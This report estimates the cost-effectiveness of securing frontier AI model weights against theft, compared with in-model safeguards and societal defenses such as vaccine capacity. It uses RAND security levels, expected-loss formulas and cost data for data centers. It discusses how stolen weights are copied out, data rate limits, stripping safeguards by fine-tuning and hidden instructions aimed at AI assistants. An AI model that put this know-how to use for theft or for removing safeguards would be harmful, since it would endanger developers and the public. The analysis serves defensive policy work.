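# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of AI weight security, in-model defenses and societal defenses

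## What is being compared?

A handful of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems available, and some of these models may be good enough at biology or hacking to help someone cause large-scale harm. A company or government worried about the theft of such a model can spend money on making it harder to steal (weight security), changing it so that a stolen copy is less dangerous (in-model defense), or making society harder to hurt, for instance with more vaccine capacity or better-defended power grids (societal defense). Comparing the cost-effectiveness of these three approaches means estimating how much harm each prevents per dollar. That depends on how likely a theft is, who the thief would be, and what the thief could have done without the model.

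### Weights, and why a copy is enough

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. The developer runs a huge amount of data through the model and adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND. The study's scales for attackers and defenses appear below.

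Producing the file is the expensive part. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Using a finished model is cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs computing hardware and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of calculations that the numbers fit into. The architecture is a weak obstacle, because an engineer can memorize it and a thief might work it out from the weights.

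Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file gives its holder a working model at once.

The developer also cannot undo the theft. A company can fix a flaw in ordinary software by sending out an update, but a developer cannot update or shut down a stolen model on the thief's machines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the same problem for open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, copy and pass on indefinitely. A thief who keeps the weights secret spreads them less widely, but the developer still cannot get them back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly,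 citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Weight security therefore helps only before a theft, and it has no value for a model whose weights the developer has already published.

### Attackers and security levels

How hard a file is to steal depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

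| Attacker tier | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most opportunistic professional attacks |
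| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3: can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people with varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4: can likely stop most standard operations by such institutions |
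| OC5 | The most capable states, on their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

The budgets leave out whatever the attacker built beforehand, which matters most for the highest tiers. An intelligence agency with a stock of secret software flaws can reuse them at little extra cost, so the price of building an attack from scratch overstates what a state has to pay. The budgets also rise unevenly: tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The tiers describe teams of people as they were in 2024. IFP, a US policy institute, expects AI to strengthen attackers with modest resources, in which case $1 million may eventually buy a more capable operation than OC3 describes.

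RAND groups a ten-person criminal gang and a disgruntled senior researcher together in OC3, though they have little in common, because a robust defense against either takes a similar investment.

RAND does not give a numerical definition of "likely". *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines a system as meeting a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching tier of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. Even under this definition, if ten independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would succeed.

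When RAND published the scale in 2024, it judged that no one could yet achieve SL5 and suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This makes cost-effectiveness hard to calculate, because the value of the most expensive security depends on which view is closer to the truth.

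### The three kinds of spending

Weight security covers anything that keeps the file containing the model's weights under the developer's control. One example is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which depends on the file being large. Another is an insider-threat program to detect and deter theft by the developer's own staff.

An in-model defense is a change to the model itself. A developer can leave dangerous material, such as detailed work on making viruses more transmissible, out of the training data, so that the model is less useful to an attacker. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Both changes are in the weights, so a thief who steals the weights takes the defenses too, but may be able to remove them. Özcan and colleagues note that holders of open weights can undo built-in safeguards at minimal cost and effort by fine-tuning,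 which means training the model a little further on new data. An in-model defense is therefore useful only to the extent that it survives a determined effort to remove it.

Societal defense happens outside the AI system. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the broader idea of adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner lists such measures, including building infrastructure to scale up vaccine production quickly and helping critical infrastructure operators rework their cybersecurity. These measures work the same way whether the attacker stole a model, downloaded a free one of similar ability or used no AI at all, whereas weight security helps only against theft.

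Application programming interface (API) safeguards belong to none of these groups. Most users never hold a model's weights. They send requests through an API to the developer's servers, and the developer can filter the requests, watch for signs of misuse and ban accounts. These measures don't affect someone who runs the weights on their own hardware. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, also notes that monitoring misuse is harder for openly available weights than for models available only through an API or website.

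The difference is easy to miss because people use the word "safeguards" for both. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Only safeguards inside the weights can hinder someone who has stolen them. API safeguards still affect the comparison indirectly, because the better they work, the more an attacker gains from having the weights instead of an account.

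### Expected loss and the next dollar

Expected loss is the probability of each harmful event in a year multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all events. It puts rare disasters and frequent small harms on one scale. Residual risk is the expected loss that remains after a defense is in place. The benefit-cost ratio of a measure is the expected loss it averts divided by its cost, so a measure with a ratio above 1 averts more loss than it costs.

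Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals a model and uses it in a biological attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year. The developer spends $20 million a year on weight security and cuts the chance to 1.2%. Another $20 million is then available, either for more security or for vaccine capacity that would reduce the damage by a fifth.

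| Spending (all figures invented) | Chance per year | Damage | Residual risk per year | Loss averted by this step | Benefit-cost ratio of this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $10 billion | $200 million | – | – |
| First $20 million, on security | 1.2% | $10 billion | $120 million | $80 million | 4 |
| Next $20 million, if on more security | 1.1% | $10 billion | $110 million | $10 million | 0.5 |
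| Next $20 million, if on vaccine capacity | 1.2% | $8 billion | $96 million | $24 million | 1.2 |

Security is the more important defense here in the ordinary sense, since it averts $80 million at the first step and vaccine capacity never averts close to that much. The next $20 million should still go to vaccines. Asking which defense matters most compares totals, but a budget holder needs to know what one more dollar would do, given what earlier spending has already bought.

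The order of purchase also matters. If the vaccine money had been spent first, it would have cut the expected loss from $200 million to $160 million, a ratio of 2 instead of 1.2. Every theft that security prevents leaves less damage for vaccines to reduce. A fuller calculation would treat each attacker tier separately and count only the harm that would not have happened without the theft.

In practice, the choice is often between packages of measures, because the next dollar of weight security may achieve very little until a whole package is complete. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack does not compensate for a gap somewhere else. For example, a developer can secure its network and still lose the weights to a bribed employee.

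The comparison also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer whose model is stolen loses valuable property even if the thief never hurts anyone, while a government may care mostly about harm to the public, so the same measure can be worth its cost to one and not to the other. An average also doesn't show how likely very large losses are. A guaranteed loss of $1 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected value, but few governments would treat them alike.

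### Why the comparison matters

Some people think money should move from weight security to defenses that still work after a theft, because the most capable states are hard to stop. They expect a determined state to get the weights eventually, and they doubt that any company would accept the restrictions needed to prevent it.

The premise does not settle whether the money should move. Security that fails against an OC5 operation may still stop the criminals and terrorists in OC3, and a terrorist group may be more likely than a state to release a pathogen. Defenses that work after a theft also have weaknesses, since a thief may remove the model's safeguards and a vaccine program may take years to build. The decision depends on the sizes of these effects.

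Toner has a similar preference for societal defense, but her argument does not depend on espionage. Once someone has built a model with a given ability, the cost of reproducing that ability falls fast. She says the hardware needed often shrinks from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years. She concludes that trying to keep a fixed capability from terrorists indefinitely would be invasive and futile, and that governments should use the interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build up defenses. She still sees value in limited efforts to slow the spread, because they lengthen the buffer. If she is right, security and societal defense are partly complements, because a year without a theft is worth more when someone spends it building vaccine plants. Toner limits the argument to misuse and does not extend it to the risk of AI systems escaping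 human control, or to policies aimed at who can build the most advanced models.

IFP, by contrast, has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5. Companies, meanwhile, have to consider what their competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a 2026 change to Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The revised policy separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do from industry-wide recommendations that it cannot commit to following alone. Competitors' security also affects the value of security at any single company, since a thief who fails at one developer can try a rival with a comparable model.

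No published model appears to compare all three kinds of spending, so anyone who wants a single comparison has to combine partial models and fill the gaps with assumptions. RAND's scale links security measures to the attackers they might stop, but it doesn't include the cost of reaching each level or the harm a theft would cause. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to research ideas, but explicitly decline to estimate the impact of stealing them and leave the cost-benefit analysis to each organization. Dean forecasts when American and Chinese companies will reach each level and that China will steal a leading American model in early 2027, but doesn't put a price on the resulting harm. Bernardi and colleagues provide a conceptual framework for societal defenses.

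## How can the comparison be written as a calculation?

The calculation keeps the harm that needs stolen weights apart from the harm that would have happened anyway.

T, the expected yearly harm from theft, is a sum over attacker tiers. Each tier contributes the probability that an attacker of that kind steals the weights in a given year, multiplied by the harm the theft would add. In an invented example, criminal groups in OC3 have a 3% yearly chance of stealing the weights and would do $2 billion of extra damage with them, while leading states in OC5 have a 10% chance and would do $400 million. T is then $60 million plus $40 million, or $100 million a year.

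B is the expected yearly harm that would happen even if nobody stole the weights, through routes such as open-weight models or independent development. A terrorist who fails to steal a frontier model may attack anyway with an open-weight one. The damage from that weaker attack belongs in B, and T includes only the extra damage the stolen model would have caused.

Two more numbers describe the defenses that work after a theft. The share of theft harm that remains after in-model defenses is m, and the share of all harm that remains after societal defenses is r. The yearly expected loss is then

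**r(mT + B)**

Weight security has no separate variable because it lowers the theft probabilities inside T. With only current security in place, m and r are both 1, so if T is $100 million and B is $300 million, the expected loss is $400 million. If in-model defenses halve the harm from theft (m = 0.5) and societal defenses remove a fifth of all harm (r = 0.8), the expected loss is 0.8 × (0.5 × $100 million + $300 million), or $280 million.

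The formula is a simplification made for this comparison, since no complete published model has turned up. The closest is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which estimates the risk from people who misuse a model through its developer's API. Its discussion treats societal defenses as lowering either the harm from a successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds, much as r does here, but it covers API safeguards, not theft. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats societal resilience as a limit, so a release becomes unacceptable when it creates more exposure than society can absorb. This helps a developer decide whether to publish a model, but it doesn't estimate the benefit of spending another dollar on resilience.

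### When societal spending beats security

Economists have long separated measures that make a loss less likely from measures that make it smaller. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* traces the distinction to Ehrlich and Becker in 1972 and illustrates it with a burglar alarm, which prevents losses, and a sprinkler system, which limits them. Weight security is like the alarm, and vaccine capacity is like the sprinklers. Sprinklers also work no matter what started the fire. In the formula, this matters more than whether a measure prevents or limits losses, because security and in-model defenses act only on T, while societal defenses act on both T and B.

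The table shows the yearly loss each kind of measure averts, using the invented values above (T = $100 million, B = $300 million, r = 1).

| Measure | Loss averted | With no other new defense | After in-model defenses have already halved theft harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security that cuts T by a fraction s (here 50%) | s × rmT | $50 million | $25 million |
| In-model defense that cuts m by a fraction d (here 50%) | d × rmT | $50 million | $25 million |
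| Societal defense that cuts r by a fraction q (here 20%) | q × r(mT + B) | $80 million | $70 million |

Security and societal defense avert the same amount when

**q = s × mT / (mT + B)**

The fraction on the right is theft's share of the remaining expected loss. In this example it is 25% with no other new defense, so a security package that halves theft harm is as effective as a societal program that cuts all harm by 12.5%. If the two cost the same, the societal program is more cost-effective when it cuts all harm by more than 12.5%. If their costs differ, we divide each side by the cost of its measure.

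Societal defenses already in place lower r, which reduces the loss that each measure averts and so affects whether either is worth buying. They don't affect this ranking, because r cancels out.

As in the earlier vaccine example, each defense is worth less once another works, because the terms multiply. Good in-model defenses can push the value of security toward zero, but the societal program always averts at least q × rB, which is $60 million here. This advantage disappears if the stolen model is so far ahead of everything else that B is tiny. Theft then accounts for nearly all of the harm, and security is the better investment if it cuts theft harm by a larger percentage than societal defense can.

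In a serious estimate, m would differ between tiers, because an in-model defense that stops a criminal gang may not stop a state. Societal defenses also differ by type of attack (vaccines don't protect a power grid), so it makes more sense to run the formula separately for biological and cyber attacks and add the results. The estimate should also count spillovers. Network security that protects the weights may also protect research ideas, which would lower B, and a model that never learned dangerous biology has less of it to pass on through distillation.

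The formula also covers only one year, so it leaves out the benefit of lengthening Toner's adaptation buffer, the time a government has to lower r. A model with several periods could include that benefit.

### How large a security budget makes sense

The break-even condition ranks two packages, but it doesn't show how much to spend on security in total. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) studies that problem for an ordinary firm protecting something like a customer list. In its model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. L is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks, so a firm that spends nothing more expects to lose vL.

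If the firm spends z dollars, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), which they call the security breach probability function. The firm's net benefit is

**[v − S(z, v)]L − z**

A firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the one before, and that enough spending brings that probability as close to zero as the firm likes.

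They worked out the best budget for two families of breach functions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In both families the best budget is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and it is often much lower. In one example, L is $400,000, every attack would succeed without more security, and the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach. The firm's best budget is that $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss, because halving the probability again would take another $200,000 and avert only $100,000.

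A simple case shows where 1/e comes from. Suppose every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, and let x be the number of dollars of expected loss that the first dollar averts. The best budget is ln(x)/x times the expected loss. This fraction is zero at x = 1, because even the first dollar only pays for itself. It peaks at 1/e when x is about 2.72, then falls because a budget that is small relative to the expected loss removes most of the risk.

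The 37% limit does not hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, though they had left this possibility open. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed functions that meet those assumptions and make it optimal to spend almost 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical requirement, that the second derivative be continuous, raised this to almost 100%. Hausken had already exceeded the limit, but with functions that departed further from the original model.

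In Willemson's starting example, a finite amount of money removes the threat completely, and each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk as spending approaches that amount. This pattern breaks the rule. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) explains that Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that the rule holds if the breach function is log-convex, meaning that no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

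Weight security may well fail this condition. RAND's warning about gaps implies that a package can achieve little until its last piece is in place, in which case the last dollars remove the most risk. Gordon and Loeb also say that their result assumes no new fixed costs and no spending that has to be made in large steps, and that they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. A frontier developer therefore isn't necessarily wasting money if its security budget exceeds 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless calls the rule a standard result, applies it to controls on AI agents and describes any program that spends more than a third of the expected harm as over-insuring.

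Nobody can yet check the shape of the curve against a record of thefts, because there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the rule holds, it limits security spending to 37% of rmT, the part of the loss that security can avert, not 37% of the whole loss, r(mT + B).

Gordon and Loeb also show, more usefully here, that a firm should not always spend the most on whatever is easiest to steal. In one example, with their second family of functions and the same $400,000 loss, spending is worthwhile only if v is between roughly 10% and 70%. Above that range, protection costs more than it saves. By the same logic, a developer that would almost certainly lose its weights to an OC5 operation might do best to concentrate on OC3 thieves and rely on other defenses against states. But this depends on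 the function used. In the first family, the best budget keeps rising as v rises, so the result is not a general argument for giving up on the attackers who are hardest to stop.

### When the attacker responds

Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack fixed, although a real thief can respond to new defenses by trying harder or giving up. The formula above also holds this probability fixed unless someone re-estimates T after each purchase.

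Research on terrorism has dealt with a similar problem. Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009), in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, modeled a defender who can protect against terrorism, natural disasters or both at once. Societal defense resembles the all-hazards option, and weight security resembles protection against terrorism alone. Zhuang and Bier (2007) criticized the all-hazards approach for neglecting how terrorists respond and for favoring emergency response over prevention. Their model, in *Balancing terrorism and natural disasters*, shows that more defense can make an attacker increase or reduce its effort.

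*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI systems. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender first buys discovery, which finds and fixes a weakness before anyone exploits it, and repair, which ends a compromise that has already begun. The attacker sees these purchases and then decides how much effort to put into finding the weakness.

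The attacker and defender then race to find the weakness. If the attacker finds it at rate A and the defender at rate D, the attacker finds it first with probability A/(A + D). A successful attacker gains a fixed amount per unit of time until the defender repairs the system, which takes 1/U on average, where U is the repair rate. The defender's losses build up over the same period.

The attacker gives up when D × U, the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates, reaches a threshold. The threshold equals the attacker's gain per unit of time, multiplied by the rate at which a unit of effort finds weaknesses and divided by the cost of that effort. Doubling the repair rate therefore brings the defender as close to the threshold as doubling the discovery rate. Better discovery can at first make the attacker work harder, but in this model it never makes a compromise more likely.

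Deterrence isn't always worth its price. In the paper's numerical example both rates start at 1, the threshold is 4, and the attacker wins the race half the time. The best purchase depends on what discovery and repair cost:

| Price of raising each rate by 1 | Best choice for the defender |
|---|---|
| Discovery at least 2 and repair at least 6 | Buy neither |
| Discovery at most 1, or repair at most 0.25 | Buy enough to deter the attack |
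| Anything else | Buy one or both, and accept some attacks |

At a price of 1.5 for discovery and 2 for repair, the defender buys some of each. The attacker still wins a third of the races, but the average time compromised falls from 0.5 to about 0.2 units, counting races the attacker loses as zero. These parameters are illustrative and do not come from data on real attacks.

Repair is especially effective when attacks are cheap. In a second experiment, with attack costs at their lowest, Majumdar and Chavan find that all the new money should go to repair. This allocation cuts the average time compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 units, and the defender's total cost, including losses, from 6.57 to 4.10, compared with a defender who can buy only discovery.

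This would be bad advice for protecting weights. Majumdar and Chavan study attacks on AI systems in use, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, and do not discuss copied weights. In their setting, the loss stops when the defender fixes the system, but someone who has copied the weights still has them after the developer fixes the vulnerability.

Suppose instead that copying is instant, so a successful thief gains a fixed value V however quickly the developer responds. The repair rate then drops out of the calculation, and the thief gives up only when D is at least V times the productivity of the thief's effort, divided by the cost of that effort. Repairing the weakness doesn't affect the stolen copy, though it still protects the next model.

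In practice, copying terabytes takes time, which gives the developer a chance to interrupt. If repair times are random in the way Majumdar and Chavan assume and copying takes τ days, the thief finishes before being stopped with probability e^(−Uτ). Suppose the developer takes five days on average to notice and stop an intrusion (an invented figure). Once inside, a thief who needs one day to copy the file succeeds 82% of the time, and one who needs ten days succeeds 14% of the time. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows copying, which makes fast detection and response worth paying for again.

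*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contains a related theorem about a defender who divides a fixed budget between detection, which reduces reversible harm, and prevention, which reduces the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Once the attacker's capability passes a threshold, the defender should spend the whole budget on prevention. The theorem assumes particular curves and that detection pushes attackers toward the irreversible target. It supports favoring prevention over repair when a loss is permanent, but it doesn't justify putting everything into weight security, because the defender has no option like a vaccine program that would reduce the damage after prevention fails.

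### Whose losses count

The formula adds up harm to everyone, but a company setting its own budget has little reason to do the same. In the 2025 IFP proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. For example, a foreign adversary could plant a backdoor for use in wartime without affecting the company's peacetime profits. That example involves sabotage rather than theft, but a company would also bear only a fraction of the harm if its stolen model helped someone attack a hospital on another continent.

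IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* makes the same argument about data centers and counts harm to national security and to competitors among the costs that firms don't bear. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned more generally that such costs may make it rational for private firms to spend too little on cybersecurity.

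The Gordon-Loeb model can show the size of the gap. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) describes an extension that adds everyone else's losses to the firm's own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen this year, and that the theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The first $25 million of extra security halves the chance, and further spending lowers it according to the first Gordon-Loeb family with β = 1.

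| | Company counts only its own loss | Society counts all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss before spending | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Best security budget | $25 million | $133 million |
| Chance of theft afterwards | 5% | 1.6% |
| Expected loss to everyone afterwards | $500 million | $158 million |

The company is right to stop at $25 million if it cares only about its own loss. Another $108 million would avert $342 million of expected harm, but most of the benefit would go to other people. Because returns diminish, society's best budget is only about five times the company's, even though society's loss is ten times as large.

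The two can also disagree about which defense to buy. Let p be the yearly probability of theft, K the direct cost of a theft to the company, and c the share of the resulting public harm that the company pays for, perhaps through lawsuits. The company's expected loss is roughly pK + c × rmT. This leaves out B because the company doesn't pay for harm that people do with other developers' models. Vaccines and patched power grids don't reduce pK.

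For equal spending, the company prefers societal defense only if it cuts harm by a larger percentage than security cuts theft. With the earlier values of T and B, a government that counts all the harm could prefer societal defense even if it cuts harm by only a quarter of the percentage by which security cuts theft. A company that spends heavily on security and nothing on vaccines may be acting sensibly by its own accounting, but its choice is weak evidence of what a government should fund.

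The risk of falling behind less secure rivals widens the gap, according to Nevo, but two other effects narrow it. Some of the profit that a company loses after a theft may go to competitors or customers, so it isn't all a loss to society. And if better security sends the thief to a rival with a similar model, the company avoids its loss but the public is hardly any safer. For models that could contribute to mass casualties, the harm to outsiders is probably large enough to outweigh both effects. If a theft would mainly cost the developer money, the company's own budget could be about right, or even too high.

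## What does stronger weight security cost?

Published cost estimates for weight security are scarce. Nevo says that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions" of dollars, and no comparable figure for SL3 or SL4 has turned up. RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly with each level, but its benchmarks list security measures without their costs.

Stronger weight security requires spending on buildings, hardware and staff. It can also delay the opening of data centers, which reduces their revenue, and limit researchers' access to their own models, so they get less done. These indirect costs are harder to see, but could easily exceed the direct ones.

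### What drives the cost at each level

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The measures here come from RAND's benchmarks.

| Level | Measures that drive the cost | Main costs | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Fewer people with access to the weights; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; an insider-threat program; elite outside testers | Engineers, monitoring staff, some inconvenience for researchers | None found |
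| SL4 | Hardware limits on output; isolated storage; special hardware at every external connection; a security team that can find unknown software flaws | New hardware, scarce specialists, slower work | None found |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; very few trusted suppliers; eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3 | New buildings, custom hardware and software, vetting, severe limits on daily work | "Tens of billions" for full-scale facilities (Nevo) |

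Much of the disagreement about SL3 is over how many employees should have access to the weights. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The cost of cutting access depends on whether the researchers who lose it can still work with the model. RAND recommends a restricted interface that lets them do so but makes the weights hard to copy. Building one takes engineering time, but is probably much cheaper than keeping most researchers away from the model.

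At SL4, RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware or software assurances at the most critical points, so the developer has to build protections into hardware. This may mean changing how it sets up its data centers. The experts disagreed sharply about one of these protections, the hardware limit on outgoing data. Some called it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

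The side effects of limiting how fast data can leave the system depend on what the model is used for. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it out would take a year at a limit of about 250,000 bits per second. Ordinary text needs roughly 32 bits per token, so the same limit allows nearly 8,000 tokens per second. That is enough for about 160 chatbot users at once if each receives 50 tokens per second (an invented figure). A research team that only needs test scores and summaries might never notice the limit, but a popular public service couldn't operate under it.

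MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that isolation can be far cheaper if it tolerates very slow leaks. A thief limited to 5,000 bits per second would need more than three years to copy a 70-billion-parameter model, which is small by frontier standards.

SL5 adds restrictions that would disrupt almost any company. The developer has to write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source. It also has to put security ahead of keeping the service running, so an engineer can't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

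### Buildings, hardware and people

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed list of what a developer would have to buy for SL5, but no cost estimate. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that works with AI companies, government specialists and data center operators.

It places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a larger research network that has no outside connections. The buildings follow US government standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with continuous barriers in the walls, floor and ceiling, and shielding against radio signals. Server racks in the enclaves need their own shielding, which cuts emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

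The layout that secure enclaves require may cost more than their physical barriers. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and enclaves can't exchange large amounts of data over a network, so staff would have to carry encrypted drives between them. A developer that spreads a training run across several sites might have to redesign that process or give it up.

The draft leaves several expensive choices open, including whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether the racks need the full shielding specification. The required building standards also depend on whether the developer wants to prevent only theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and theft of research ideas. If the developer wants to prevent all of these, attributing the full cost to weight security would overstate the cost of preventing weight theft.

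The draft also calls for AI chips that can block access by the computer they are installed in, encrypt data moving between chips and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Chip makers have to include these features before they finalize a design, so a developer can't pay to add them later.

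Some of the technology still needs research. RAND recommended developing a device to hold the weights and let other systems use them only through a narrow interface. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) sets out a research agenda for hardware that protects weights where existing secure processors are not enough. Starting this research may be cheap compared with construction. IAPS considers important defenses underfunded and suggests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, create two program manager positions, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. The programs would cost far more than the two salaries. But many developers could use the results, so there is a good reason for governments to help pay.

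Staff costs are easier to estimate. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorized people in secure areas at all times. Keeping two people in one area around the clock takes at least nine staff working 40-hour weeks. If each cost $300,000 a year, a made-up figure for illustration, they would cost $2.7 million a year in total, which is small for a company that spends billions on data centers.

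Finding people who can pass the vetting may be harder than paying them. The draft divides jobs into five sensitivity levels, with screening repeated every 13 to 18 months. It warns that private companies may be unable to vet people well enough without government help. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) says that US security clearances are too slow for the industry, that many technical staff are not US citizens and that engineers don't want to move to remote data centers.

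RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of SL5 facility that protects models after training, using one-way data connections and mathematically verified components. RAND says developers can build these facilities now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The public summary gives no construction cost.

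Such a facility would probably cost less than making every research and training site meet SL5. But it protects the weights only once they are inside, so a thief could still take them from the training site.

### A premium on a one-gigawatt data center

Nobody has published a price for each security level, but adding a percentage to the cost of an ordinary data center gives a sense of scale. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that a typical US data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. That total includes electricity, staff, taxes, and the cost of buildings and chips spread over their useful lives.

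PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts average construction costs at about $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, before chips and servers. At that rate, a one-gigawatt building would cost about $10.7 billion up front. Epoch AI multiplies building costs by 0.13 to get yearly costs, which gives about $1.4 billion a year. Its assumptions imply about $0.6 billion more a year for electricity.

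This leaves about $6.5 billion a year. Epoch AI multiplies the upfront cost of servers and networking by 0.24 to get their annual cost. If all of the $6.5 billion pays for this equipment, the equipment costs about $27 billion upfront and the whole site about $38 billion. These estimates are rough because they combine two sources and ignore maintenance, staff, land and taxes.

| Security premium (invented) | On the building ($10.7 billion) | On the building and equipment ($38 billion) | On the total yearly cost ($8.5 billion) |
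|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $107 million | $380 million | $85 million a year |
| 5% | $535 million | $1.9 billion | $425 million a year |
| 10% | $1.07 billion | $3.8 billion | $850 million a year |

The columns are alternatives, so they shouldn't be added together. The first applies to thicker walls and secure entrances, and the second to a package that also includes special chips. The third can be compared with the expected yearly loss from theft. A 5% premium is worth paying only if it cuts that loss by at least $425 million a year. If the expected loss is only $100 million a year, as in the earlier invented example, the premium isn't worth paying even if it prevents every theft.

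The calculation also shows that Nevo's estimate for SL5 facilities is a poor guide to the cost of security. An ordinary one-gigawatt data center already costs tens of billions of dollars, so the estimate may consist mostly of spending on buildings and chips that a developer would have bought anyway.

The number of sites a developer secures may affect the total cost more than the percentage that security adds at each site. If security adds 5% to up-front costs, a developer with ten one-gigawatt sites would pay $19 billion to secure them all, but $1.9 billion to secure one and keep its most sensitive weights there. Concentrating the weights also leaves fewer places to defend, though it limits how many customers the model can serve.

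### What delay costs

Delay can cost more than the security equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data center over twelve years. It estimates that opening a US site one year late reduces its value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million, or 5.5%, and that a three-month delay costs about $178 million.

Postponed revenue accounts for most of the cost of delay. A 100-megawatt data center with recent chips can bring in nearly $200 million a month at first, and money that arrives later is worth less. Delay can also tie up capital, and an AI developer that gets its computing power late may fall behind in training better models.

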